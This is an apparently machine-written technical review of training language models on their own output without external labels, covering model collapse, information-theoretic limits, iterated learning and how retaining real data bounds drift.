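# Training on Self-Generated Data Without External Labels: Stable Structure or Drift into Error

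## What a closed training loop is and what it could converge on

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the examples in a training set more probable. In a closed training loop, the examples come from the model itself or from an earlier model in the same chain. Such a loop can run without external labels, which are correct answers or judgements from outside the model. Developers build closed loops on purpose because labels are expensive. They also create them by accident when they train on recent web pages, which contain a good deal of text that other models wrote.

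In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran a very simple training loop. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer a fixed pool of 3,000 general-knowledge questions in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, then trained it on all its answers, right and wrong. The updated model answered the same questions again, and the cycle ran five times in total. Accuracy on a separate test of 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but on the 20% of test questions where the model was most confident, it fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

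A generation is one round of producing data and training on them. The generator is the model that writes the data, and the student is the model that learns from them. In the trivia loop, the student starts as a copy of the generator. A pseudo-label is an answer that a model writes and that training then treats as correct. Real data are any data from outside the loop, labelled or not, so the 3,000 questions are real data but the answers are not.

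### Kinds of loop

Some generators write whole documents. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models only the marker that opens a text, let them write up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and trained on about five million tokens of the result. Other generators only fill in answers for fixed inputs, as in the trivia loop. This difference affects what can drift. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) points out that, with unlimited data, training on next-word prediction reproduces the training data's distribution for each context, provided that every relevant context still appears. A fixed list ensures that the same questions keep appearing, but when a model writes its own documents, any subject it stops writing about drops out of the next training set.

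Loops also differ in the student's starting weights. A developer can train each student from scratch, restart every generation from the same base model, or carry the weights forward from the last generation. Sumit and colleagues carried them forward. *Break Step* (2026) describes a loop that trains a fresh copy of StableLM-2-1.6B in each of three generations, using 2,100 texts that the previous generation wrote. *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024) finds that some earlier self-training methods for reasoning restart from the base model and others carry the weights forward.

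When weights carry forward between generations, it is hard to tell what changed the model, because five more rounds of training would have changed it on any data. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) controls for this by training a second lineage from the same starting model, for the same amount of training, on fresh real text at every generation. Any difference between the two lineages is then due to the source of the text. Restarting from the original weights each generation removes the accumulated training but does not by itself remove the drift, because the synthetic text still carries over. *SIGMA* (2026) compared restarting with carrying weights forward under otherwise matched conditions, and even with restarts its measure of variety fell mildly and steadily through 50 generations.

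Real data may also stay in the mix. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training distribution at generation t as

(1 − λₜ) × human data + λₜ × the current model's output,

where λₜ is the synthetic share. At λₜ = 1 the student sees only synthetic data. Xie and Hu's subject, model collapse, is the decline that can follow over many generations. Some authors mean by it the loss of rare content, others the loss of variety or of accuracy, and a loop can suffer one without the others. Ordinary distillation, in which a student learns from another model's output, differs in that it usually happens once and nothing feeds back.

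### Settling is not the same as being right

Debates about closed loops often run together whether a loop settles, what it settles on, and whether that is correct. A short derivation shows how far apart these can lie. Suppose that the student trains on everything the generator produces, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y. Training on y moves the weights in the direction ∇ log p(y), which makes y more probable. Averaged over the model's own samples, the movement is

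Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The pushes cancel. Actual samples are finite and add noise, which has consequences of its own over many generations, but there is no systematic pull in any direction. Sumit and colleagues checked this in a single run that came close to the ideal, with one pass over untruncated samples. The model's entropy on its own answers, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, was 0.292 nats at the start and 0.296 four rounds later.

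The derivation does not depend on whether y is true, so it holds for a very good model and a very bad one. If a model stops changing under this kind of training, that shows only that it reproduces itself.

The student could train on the majority vote, the most frequent answer among many samples, instead of on every sample. An example is the question of which city is the capital of Australia (it is Canberra), assuming enough samples that chance plays no part.

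| Model's answers at the start | The next generation trains on | Where the loop rests | Share correct at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 60%, Sydney 40% | all samples | Canberra 60%, Sydney 40% | 60% |
| Canberra 40%, Sydney 60% | all samples | Canberra 40%, Sydney 60% | 40% |
| Canberra 60%, Sydney 40% | the majority answer | Canberra 100% | 100% |
| Canberra 40%, Sydney 60% | the majority answer | Sydney 100% | 0% |

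All four loops are stable. In the last two, the model becomes perfectly consistent, and an observer without an atlas could not tell those two loops apart.

Real models behave much like the bottom half of the table when they train on one question at a time. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems and rewarded it for confidence in its own output. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how this happens when voting determines the reward. If a wrong answer is popular enough to win the vote, samples that agree with it are rewarded and correct samples are not, so the wrong answer has a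 larger share of the next vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) accepts this account for a fixed question but argues that it is weak evidence about training on many questions at once, where the effects of separate wrong labels may cancel.

A loop can also converge on useless behaviour. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, describe a judge model that had to infer what a user wanted and then decide whether a reply complied. They trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell at every iteration until it rejected nearly everything, although the replies it judged never changed. Each round of criticism looked reasonable when read alone. The case comes from unfinished work, and Li and colleagues give no figures for it.

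### What a loop cannot add

There is a general argument that a loop without outside input cannot learn anything new about the world. Li and colleagues set it out for self-training. Consider the chain

world → real data → model → synthetic data → next model,

in which each item depends on earlier ones only through the item just before it. The mutual information I(W; M) between the world W and a model M is the number of bits by which knowledge of M reduces uncertainty about W. The data processing inequality states that this quantity can never increase along the chain:

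I(W; next model) ≤ I(W; synthetic data) ≤ I(W; model) ≤ I(W; real data).

The proof takes a few lines. Let S be the synthetic data that a model M writes. The information that M and S jointly carry about W splits in two ways:

I(W; M, S) = I(W; M) + I(W; S | M) = I(W; S) + I(W; M | S).

Since S depends on the world only through M, it adds no information about the world once M is known, so I(W; S | M) is zero. Therefore I(W; S) cannot exceed I(W; M). The same reasoning applies to every other link.

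In a simple example, the only fact about the world is whether a switch is on or off, and both are equally likely. A model that reports the position correctly 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information about it. If the synthetic data miscopy the model's report 10% of the time, the data are right 82% of the time and carry 0.32 bits. If the next model miscopies those data at the same rate, it is right about 76% of the time and carries 0.20 bits. Later steps in the chain cannot recover the information lost in the first copy, however carefully they are done.

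The choice of starting weights changes what the inequality implies. The chain describes a student trained from scratch on only the synthetic data. A student that starts from the generator's weights also gets the generator's knowledge through those weights, so the bound still holds from model to model, but the text no longer limits how much knowledge is passed on. A student that restarts from the base model can recover information the previous generation lost, but it still cannot exceed the base model, because everything else in the loop is derived from that model.

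Li and colleagues also say that finite samples and imperfect training usually make the information loss strict, so that performance degrades. Strict loss is plausible, but the inequality alone doesn't establish that performance degrades. It gives the direction of the change but not its speed, and the trivia loop lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy over five generations. Information is also different from accuracy. A model that reports the switch wrongly 90% of the time carries the same 0.53 bits about it as one that is right 90% of the time, and reversing its answers would raise its accuracy from 10% to 90%.

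### Why scores can rise anyway

That last case is artificial, but language models have something like it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in four samples out of ten, and the six wrong answers all differ from one another. A user who draws one sample gets the right answer 40% of the time. A user who draws ten and takes the most frequent answer gets it right nearly always, and if the model then trains on that answer, one sample is enough. Selecting the most frequent answer and training on it has made the model more accurate without any new information about the world.

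Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening and centre their account on it in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They start by observing that models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one. The probability a model gives to a particular answer is easy to compute, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is intractable in the worst case. In experiments on seven models and six tasks, they drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This often worked better than the usual method of choosing the most likely next token at each step. They then trained models on answers chosen in this way and kept a good part of the benefit. Their account depends on the answers to which a model gives high probability tending to be correct, and nothing inside the loop ensures that they are.

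Alemohammad and colleagues report gains without any such selection. Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small open model, improved at reasoning, mathematics and code after training on its own unprompted text, while training on the same amount of text from a public corpus did not produce those gains. They take this as evidence that the model had capabilities from pretraining, the first long phase of training on text, that its ordinary behaviour did not fully express. The same procedure did not improve LLaMA-3.2-1B at mathematics and made it worse at code, which fits the idea that a loop can bring out only capabilities the model already has. Some of the Qwen model's gains were also short-lived. On one set of school mathematics problems, its score peaked early in training and then fell. These results do not conflict with the zero average push derived above, because the models trained on the same text 40 times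 and some of that text came from a deliberately altered sampling distribution.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object to mutual information itself as a measure, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of chess already contain every good move. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess using only the rules and games against itself, and it would be odd to say that it had learned nothing. For a cleaner demonstration, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 binary cells after 48 steps under a fixed rule. Under one rule the models learned the task almost at once; under a second they made no progress; under a third they improved slowly for as long as training continued, and learned far more structure. The three rules are equally short, so the difference lies in what the computation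 produced.

This is a good objection, and it limits the inequality to the kind of observer for which it holds. But the objection applies only to what follows from the loop's existing contents. A model can find good chess moves by computing longer because they follow from the rules of chess, but it cannot work out the capital of Australia this way if it has never seen that fact and nothing in the loop implies it.

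### What counts as outside information

Li and colleagues call a loop information-open when some signal shapes the training data or the training, the model's current output does not by itself determine that signal, and the signal carries information about the task that the loop lacked. If E is the signal, the bound for one generation becomes

I(W; next model) ≤ I(W; model) + I(W; E | model).

The added term is the information about the world that E adds to what the model already provides. New text from people, labeled or not, can supply it, and so can a program's output. He et al. distinguish rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement from rewards based on compilers, proof checkers and simulators. They note that a compiler does not become a weaker check as the model improves.

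"Without human labels" is therefore a poor guide to whether a loop is closed in this sense. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods on five levels by how much people still supply, from a person providing a target for every example to tasks, rewards and model all developing together. The middle level covers any reward that does not rest mainly on human judgement, including both a model's vote among its own answers and the result of running a program. The paper distinguishes these two by their source of evidence, and that distinction matters more than the level for the question of truth.

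Li and colleagues count a judge as external if it stays frozen while the student trains. But a judge that is an earlier copy of the same model can restore only what later generations have lost, while one trained on other data can add new information.

Prompts also bring outside information into the loop. The people who wrote the 3,000 trivia questions supplied no answers, but a model can learn from a question about who won a certain war that the war happened and that somebody won it. The choice of questions also determines which parts of its knowledge the model uses in training. Alemohammad and colleagues removed the prompts so that any structure in the text had to come from the model. They still sampled at three different temperatures, where temperature controls how random the sampling is. A developer who kept whichever temperature scored best on a benchmark would have let information from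 the benchmark's answer key into the loop.

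## What happens when each generation learns only from the last

Finite samples add chance errors to training. These errors matter most in a replacement loop, where each generation trains only on data produced by the generation immediately before it. A coin example can show how the errors build up.

### Two ways to learn a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p. A learner watches n flips, estimates p, and makes a new coin that lands heads with the estimated probability. The next learner does the same with the new coin, and so on. A maximum-likelihood learner picks the probability that makes the flips it saw most likely, which is the share of heads, so seven heads in ten flips gives an estimate of 0.7.

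On average this learner is right. The expected share of heads in n flips is p, so the expected bias of every later coin is still p, however long the line. But each single estimate misses by a little, and the next learner cannot tell the miss from the truth. One way to measure the damage is the chance that two flips of the same coin differ, 2p(1 − p), which is a simple measure of variety. The new estimate p′ has variance p(1 − p)/n, so

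E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − (p² + p(1 − p)/n) = (1 − 1/n) p(1 − p).

Each generation of n flips removes 1/n of the remaining expected variety. With ten flips per generation, 35% is left after ten generations and about half a percent after fifty. Eventually a learner sees only heads or only tails in its ten flips and makes a coin that always lands that way. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that every such chain ends at a bias of 0 or 1. Because the expected bias stays constant, the chance of ending at all heads equals the original probability of heads, p. A coin that starts at 90% heads therefore has a 90% chance of ending at all heads and a 10% chance of ending at all tails.

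Now take a learner with a prior, meaning expectations that it holds before it sees any flips. A convenient prior for a coin is the Beta(a, b) distribution, which acts as if the learner had already seen a heads and b tails. After k heads in n flips, the learner's updated beliefs, its posterior, are Beta(a + k, b + n − k). This learner draws a bias at random from the posterior and makes the next coin with it. The expected new bias is (a + np)/(n + a + b). If m = a/(a + b) is the bias that the prior expects, a line of algebra gives

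E[p′] − m = n/(n + a + b) × (p − m).

The gap between the coin and the learner's expectation therefore shrinks by the same factor each generation. With a = b = 1, which makes every bias equally likely in advance, and n = 10, the factor is 10/12, so 16% of the original gap remains after ten generations. The table shows both kinds of chain starting from a coin with 90% heads, averaged over many runs with ten flips per generation.

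| Generation | Maximum likelihood: heads | Maximum likelihood: two flips differ | Posterior sampling: heads | Posterior sampling: two flips differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 18% | 90% | 18% |
| 1 | 90% | 16% | 83% | 24% |
| 5 | 90% | 11% | 66% | 32% |
| 10 | 90% | 6% | 56% | 33% |
| Long run | 90% | 0% | 50% | 33% |

The maximum-likelihood chain loses its variety. The posterior-sampling chain ends up with more variety than the original coin had, but it retains no information about that coin. The bias keeps changing from one generation to the next, while its distribution converges to the prior, so in the long run any one coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

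More data per generation slows both processes but does not change how they end. With 1,000 flips per generation, the maximum-likelihood chain takes about 690 generations to lose half its variety, and the posterior-sampling chain takes about 350 to lose half its signal.

### Rare words and shrinking spreads

If a word makes up a share p of a language model's output and words are drawn independently, the chance that it is missing from a sample of n words is (1 − p)ⁿ. A word expected to appear once in the sample is missing 37% of the time, and a word expected to appear five times is missing 0.7% of the time. If each model gives zero probability to words missing from its training sample, no later generation can produce a word once it is missed.

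Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that this resampling of words is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard population genetics model of how the frequencies of gene variants change by chance when none has an advantage. A rare word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, but the word still disappears because its actual share fluctuates and cannot recover from zero. Riis also describes how losing longer patterns makes prose more generic, even when every individual word survives. A model that predicts the next word from the last few words needs examples of each context, so when a distinctive context drops out of the data, the model falls back on a shorter one.

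The loss can be slow. According to Suresh and colleagues, a word that occurred λ times in the original data survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that occurred 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations. The time it takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred, so they conclude that simple models with large samples take a long time to lose common words. The result does not guarantee slow loss for the many words and facts that occur only once or twice.

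The usual test case for quantities such as brightness or height is a Gaussian, or bell curve. Each learner draws n numbers from its predecessor's curve and fits a new mean and variance by maximum likelihood. The fitted variance is on average 1 − 1/n times the old one, because the learner measures the spread around its own sample's mean, which is closer to the sample than the predecessor's mean is. With n = 100, on average 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations.

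The standard correction for this is to divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance exactly constant. Suresh and colleagues show that the chain still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%, so the product of many such factors tends towards zero in almost every run. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant. The same skew affects the uncorrected chain, where the average variance after 100 generations is 37% of its starting value, but a typical run keeps only about 13%.

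The mean also drifts. In the uncorrected chain, its expected squared movement over the whole run adds up to exactly the original variance, so the curve shrinks to a single point about as far from the original mean as one ordinary draw would be. Similarly, the coin chain ends on heads with the same probability as a single flip of the first coin. In both cases, endless replacement preserves about as much of the original distribution as one sample from it.

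### The first collapse experiments, and a test of pure sampling loss

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* that the variance of a repeatedly refitted Gaussian goes to zero, and that the rare content in the tail of the original data disappears over successive rounds. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) proved the same about the Gaussian and studied image generators trained on their own output. Both groups found that fresh real data halt the decline. Developers often bias an image generator towards its best-looking output. Inside a training loop, individual images then stay good while their range narrows faster, as Le (2026) summarises in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*.

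Images don't fit the coin model neatly because there are so many possible pictures that a generator never strictly loses one, as *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out. Researchers therefore usually model images with Gaussians and text with drift over separate words.

These early results did not show how much of the loss in a trained model comes from sampling alone. Le tested this with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it and let a researcher count exactly what a model has learned. Le trained one on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, had it write a text of the same length, trained a new model on that text, and continued for 12 generations. Other chains started from *Moby-Dick*. By the end, the training text kept 20% of its original rare words in the Darwin chains and 18% in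 the Melville chains. A calculation that only resampled word counts, with nothing fitted to the results, gave the same figures. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose 7.7-fold on human text in the Darwin chains and 4.1-fold in the Melville chains. One late sample reads "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

A small neural network that writes one character at a time did worse than the calculation predicted, keeping only 4% of its rare words after six generations, because it misspelled most of them the first time it wrote them. The language model OPT-125m, in the set-up that Shumailov and colleagues had used, kept 59% after ten generations, compared with the 33% predicted from sampling alone. Every generation in that set-up starts again from the same pretrained weights, and Le's explanation is that those weights supply words that the chain's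 text no longer contains.

Le trained OPT-125m on research abstracts that people wrote after its pretraining, with 30% fresh text in each generation. Chains that restarted from the pretrained weights levelled off, while chains that carried their weights forward kept getting worse at predicting rare words. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a trained network in general terms as behaving like Wright–Fisher drift plus a bias of its own, which has a direction and a measurable size.

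Sampling errors point in random directions, but a bias pushes the same way in every generation. The bias can therefore determine where a long chain of generations ends up, as the prior did for the second coin learner.

### Why the prior is where the chain comes to rest

Linguists and psychologists developed the theory of this process, which they call iterated learning, well before it became a concern for language models. Each learner picks up a language, or any other pattern, from the behaviour of an earlier learner and then produces the examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proved that if the learners all share one prior and sample from their posteriors, the chain converges to that prior, whatever the first learner saw.

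To prove this, let h be a hypothesis, such as a coin's bias or a grammar, and let d be the data that one learner passes to the next. The prior is P(h), and a learner who holds h produces d with probability P(d | h). By Bayes' rule, the next learner's posterior is P(h | d) = P(d | h)P(h)/P(d), where P(d) is the sum of P(d | h)P(h) over all hypotheses.

Suppose that at some generation the hypotheses are already distributed according to the prior. The data that come out of that generation then have distribution P(d), and the probability that the next learner adopts h is

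Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

with the sums running over all possible data. The last step holds because the probabilities of all the data that h could produce add up to 1. So a chain that reaches the prior stays there. To get there from any starting point, the chain must be able to move from every hypothesis to every other, and it must not cycle with a fixed period. Given both conditions, a standard theorem on random chains does the rest. The maximum-likelihood coin fails the first condition, since no later learner can leave 0 or 1, and that is why its end point still depends on where it began.

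Griffiths and Kalish also noticed that this procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling, which statisticians already used to draw from a joint distribution of two quantities by drawing each in turn, given the current value of the other. A chain of learners draws a hypothesis given the data, then data given the hypothesis, and so on. In ordinary statistical work, some real observations stay fixed throughout and keep the samples near the truth. A replacement loop has no fixed observations, so it converges to the prior. The link to Gibbs sampling also explains why the distance to the prior shrinks by a roughly constant factor per generation, such as the 10/12 in the coin example.

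In this theorem, Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to mean everything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, including memory limits and knowledge from other data as well as innate beliefs. For a pretrained language model, that would include most of what it learned from human text. A model that converges to its prior can therefore still be fairly knowledgeable, but the data that started the loop have no influence on where it ends, however accurate they were.

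### Learners that pick the best hypothesis

The result changes if each learner adopts the single most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one. Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages, in which each learner hears one remark about one object. Suppose the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and the prior favours the first language 60 to 40. Learners who sample end up speaking the first language 60% of the time.

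When learners pick the most probable language, they end up speaking the one their prior favors about 95% of the time. Half of the remarks they hear are equally likely in either language, and in those cases their slight preference decides which one they pick. The figure is the same for any prior between 50% and 95%, so the long-run outcome shows which language the learners prefer but not how strongly. In general, such chains concentrate on the hypotheses with the highest prior probability, and the amount and quality of the data passed on now affect the final distribution as well as how quickly the chain reaches it.

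Neural-network training seems closer to this second case. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual training method, can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. Their theorem also assumes that learners know how their data were generated. Sampling at a low temperature breaks that assumption, because the student treats the sharpened output as if it came from its predecessor's unaltered distribution. Both departures suggest that a language-model loop would exaggerate its prior preferences rather than just reproduce them.

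Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, ran the coin chain on language models and found both kinds of learner. They did not train the models. In each round, they told a model how many of ten flips had landed heads, asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips, and used its answer as the bias for the next ten. Earlier researchers had seen such chains collect at the two extremes and had interpreted this as the model's prior. Cui and Yu point out that a maximum-likelihood learner with no prior would produce the same pattern.

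Varying the starting value helps distinguish the two kinds of learner, because only a chain that samples from a posterior should reach the same distribution from every start. On the coin task, GPT-4o-mini's distribution shifted with the start, as the maximum-likelihood formula predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each reached the same distribution from every start, centred on a fair coin for the two Claude models and skewed towards tails for Llama. When the task was to guess how long a person of a given age would live, no model's final distribution depended on the start. The same model can therefore behave like a posterior sampler on one task and a maximum-likelihood learner on another, and a stable outcome from a single start is not enough to identify its prior.

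The theorem also assumes that learners receive only examples from their predecessor. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) simulated learners who each made one new observation of the world and passed on a compressed version of their beliefs. When the message could carry only a few bits, later generations did worse than the first. When it could carry enough, roughly nine bits in their example, knowledge accumulated for 20 generations even though copying was still imperfect.

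A similar effect occurs when language-model agents leave notes for one another. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested chains of eight agents. Each agent played one round of a game with hidden rules, then left a 300-character note for the next. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory learns in four rounds. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. In the games where the loss was greatest, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of the loss when agents could consult the complete record of earlier rounds.

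### Chains of people

Kalish, Griffiths and a third psychologist tested the convergence prediction on 288 students in 2007. Each student learned from 50 examples, with feedback, how the width of one bar on a screen related to the height of another, and then took a test without feedback. The test answers became the next student's training examples, though nobody told the students this. The students formed 32 chains of nine. Eight chains started from a rising straight line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve, and eight from random pairs.

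Earlier studies had found that people expect such relationships to be rising straight lines. The answers became rising straight lines in 28 of the 32 chains, usually within a few generations. Three chains settled on a falling line and one did not settle. In eleven chains, at least one generation passed a falling line to the next, which fits a prior with most of its weight on rising lines and some on falling ones. Nine generations are too few to measure the exact long-run distribution, so the experiment supports the general prediction better than the precise theorem.

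In the chains that began with random pairs, the original data contained no straight line. The learners created one by repeatedly misremembering noise in the same direction. To them, the line would look like something they had found in the data.

### How a bottleneck creates order

Language evolution researchers were interested in iterated learning because of this effect. In a compositional language, parts of an expression carry parts of its meaning, as in "red circle", while in a holistic language each meaning has its own unrelated word. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, report that compositional languages emerge from holistic ones when each learner must learn the language from a small sample, a constraint they call a bottleneck.

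To see the mechanism, suppose a language has the words "ba" for red circle, "bi" for red square and "ka" for blue circle, but the irregular word "mo" for blue square. Each learner hears four utterances about randomly chosen shapes, so the chance of never hearing "mo" is (3/4)⁴, or 32%. A learner who has not heard it but needs to mention a blue square will probably say "ki", by analogy with "ka" and "bi", and later learners will never hear "mo". The irregular word has about a 2% chance of lasting ten generations. The bottleneck would keep learners from hearing a regular word such as "ki" just as often, but a learner who has picked up the pattern can rebuild it.

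This account still requires a learner who prefers patterns. Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners choosing among 4 compositional and 256 holistic languages. When the learners sampled from their posteriors, the compositional languages appeared at the frequency set by the prior, whether each learner heard one utterance or ten. A narrow bottleneck made the chain reach that frequency sooner but did not increase the frequency.

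The bottleneck mattered a good deal when learners picked the most probable language. With half of the prior probability on the compositional group and a 5% error rate, learners who heard one or two utterances used only compositional languages, and holistic languages began to appear when they heard three. With 1% of the prior on the compositional group, these learners never chose a compositional language. So a bottleneck can greatly magnify a preference for compositional languages, but only if learners already have one.

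### Language models as a chain of learners

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether self-trained language models behave as this theory predicts. They ran the openly available models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, with five random seeds per condition. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts at temperature 0.8. Guo and colleagues then trained the original base model on those texts and used the result as the next generator. Because every generation restarted from the same base model, every learner had the same prior, as the theorem requires.

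Verbs gave the clearest evidence of a bias. In a test set of English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% over the ten generations. Rare irregular verbs changed first. By the third generation the models were writing "wringed" for "wrung", while "went" mostly lasted to the end. German and Turkish shifted in the same direction. Sampling loss alone doesn't predict this shift, because it leaves the expected share of each form unchanged and would make some chains more irregular. The sampling settings caused part of the shift, since regularity reached 92% at temperature 0.5, but it still rose from 62% to 81% at temperature 1.0.

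Guo and colleagues' central prediction was that compositionality would rise at first, as exceptions disappear, and then fall, as useful distinctions disappear too. They based this on laboratory experiments with people, which had shown that transmission alone eventually produces a degenerate language, in which a few words stand for everything, because such a language is the easiest to learn. Languages stay compositional only if speakers also need to be understood. Guo and colleagues measured compositionality by how closely differences in meaning between sentences match differences in grammatical form, on a scale where human text scores about 0.43.

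| Llama-2 condition | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificially regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, random 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The first row shows the rise and fall, and Mistral followed nearly the same path. The number of independent dimensions of meaning in the text, measured separately, stayed near 12 up to generation 3 and then dropped to about 7, which fits the idea that exceptions disappear before distinctions do. The peak came earlier with tighter bottlenecks, arriving in the first or second generation when each generation had 5,000 texts instead of 50,000. Rare constructions also lost far more of their variety than common ones, though sampling alone would produce such a difference.

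Guo and colleagues included the artificially regular text to test whether the early rise merely reflects the removal of noise from ordinary writing. It is weak evidence against that explanation, because the rise from 0.52 to 0.54 is no larger than the spread between random seeds at generation 10, where scores in the unfiltered condition ran from 0.29 to 0.33. The second row is better evidence for convergence, because two very different starting texts led to almost the same score, as expected if the learner determines the outcome. Their fifth prediction, about word frequencies, is harder to interpret. They read a flatter frequency curve as a sign of narrowing, but on its own a flatter curve means that the model uses its words more evenly.

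The paper calls the match with iterated learning a structural correspondence, because nobody has shown when ordinary training approximates sampling from a posterior. Still, the theory predicted a direction of change, which pure drift does not, and the results from both models matched that prediction.

In the last row of the table, a larger model, Llama-2-13B, scored each text on whether a reader could answer questions from it, find it consistent and summarise it faithfully. Guo and colleagues kept the top 70%. Discarding 30% at random did not have the same effect, so the benefit depended on a judgement that the chain's own text could not supply. The scorer did not need to come from the same model family as the generator, since one from a different family gave nearly the same result, 0.47.

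## How much real data keeps a loop near the truth

Unlike a replacement loop, which discards all earlier data, developers usually keep at least some of theirs. Old text stays on the web and in their archives as new text, some of it machine-written, is added. Training on all of this text, old and new, is called accumulation, and it changes the outcome a good deal, even when no real data are added after the first generation.

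### What keeping the old data does

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two in linear regression, where the errors can be calculated exactly. Each data point has d input numbers, x, and an outcome y = x·w* + noise, where w* is the true list of weights and the noise has variance σ². A learner fits weights ŵ to T points by least squares. It then generates new outcomes for the same inputs, using ŵ and fresh noise of the same variance, and the next learner fits those.

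Let uᵢ be the error in the weights that the noise in batch i would cause on its own. The first learner gets ŵ₁ = w* + u₁. Under replacement, the second learner sees only outcomes that came from ŵ₁, so it gets ŵ₁ + u₂, and after n generations

ŵₙ = w* + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

These errors are uncorrelated and equally large on average, so the expected squared error is n times the first learner's.

Under accumulation, learner n fits all n batches together. Since every batch has the same inputs, the joint fit is just the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first n − 1 of those fits average to ŵₙ₋₁, and the new batch on its own would give ŵₙ₋₁ + uₙ. Therefore

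ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + (ŵₙ₋₁ + uₙ)]/n = ŵₙ₋₁ + uₙ/n.

The new error enters with weight 1/n because the new batch is only 1/n of the data. Squaring the weights, the expected squared error is the first learner's multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however large n becomes.

Part of this benefit comes from having a larger training set. To separate the two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a learner that trains on n batches in generation n, all generated by the latest model. Its error is multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit.

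| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing sample | Accumulation | Real share of the accumulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 1% |
| Long run | no limit | no limit | 1.645 | 0% |

So the error stays bounded even as the share of real data goes to zero. The early synthetic batches help because they came from models that were still close to the truth.

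The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and that T is at least d + 2. The first learner's error is then σ²d/(T − d − 1). The inputs are real and identical in every generation, so only the outcomes can drift, which makes this an easier case than a loop in which a model writes whole documents.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained from scratch in each generation on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. A GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters started with a test loss of 1.82 (lower is better). By the fourth generation, the loss had fallen to 1.74 under accumulation and risen to 2.39 under replacement, where it reached 2.91 by the tenth. Sampling at temperature 0.3 instead of 1.0 raised the tenth-generation loss under replacement to 9.85 but barely changed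 the loss under accumulation. The improvement under accumulation differs from the regression result, in which later learners are always slightly worse. Each model made one pass through its data, so later models in the accumulating chain trained for longer, which may explain the improvement.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were real only in that they came from outside the loop.

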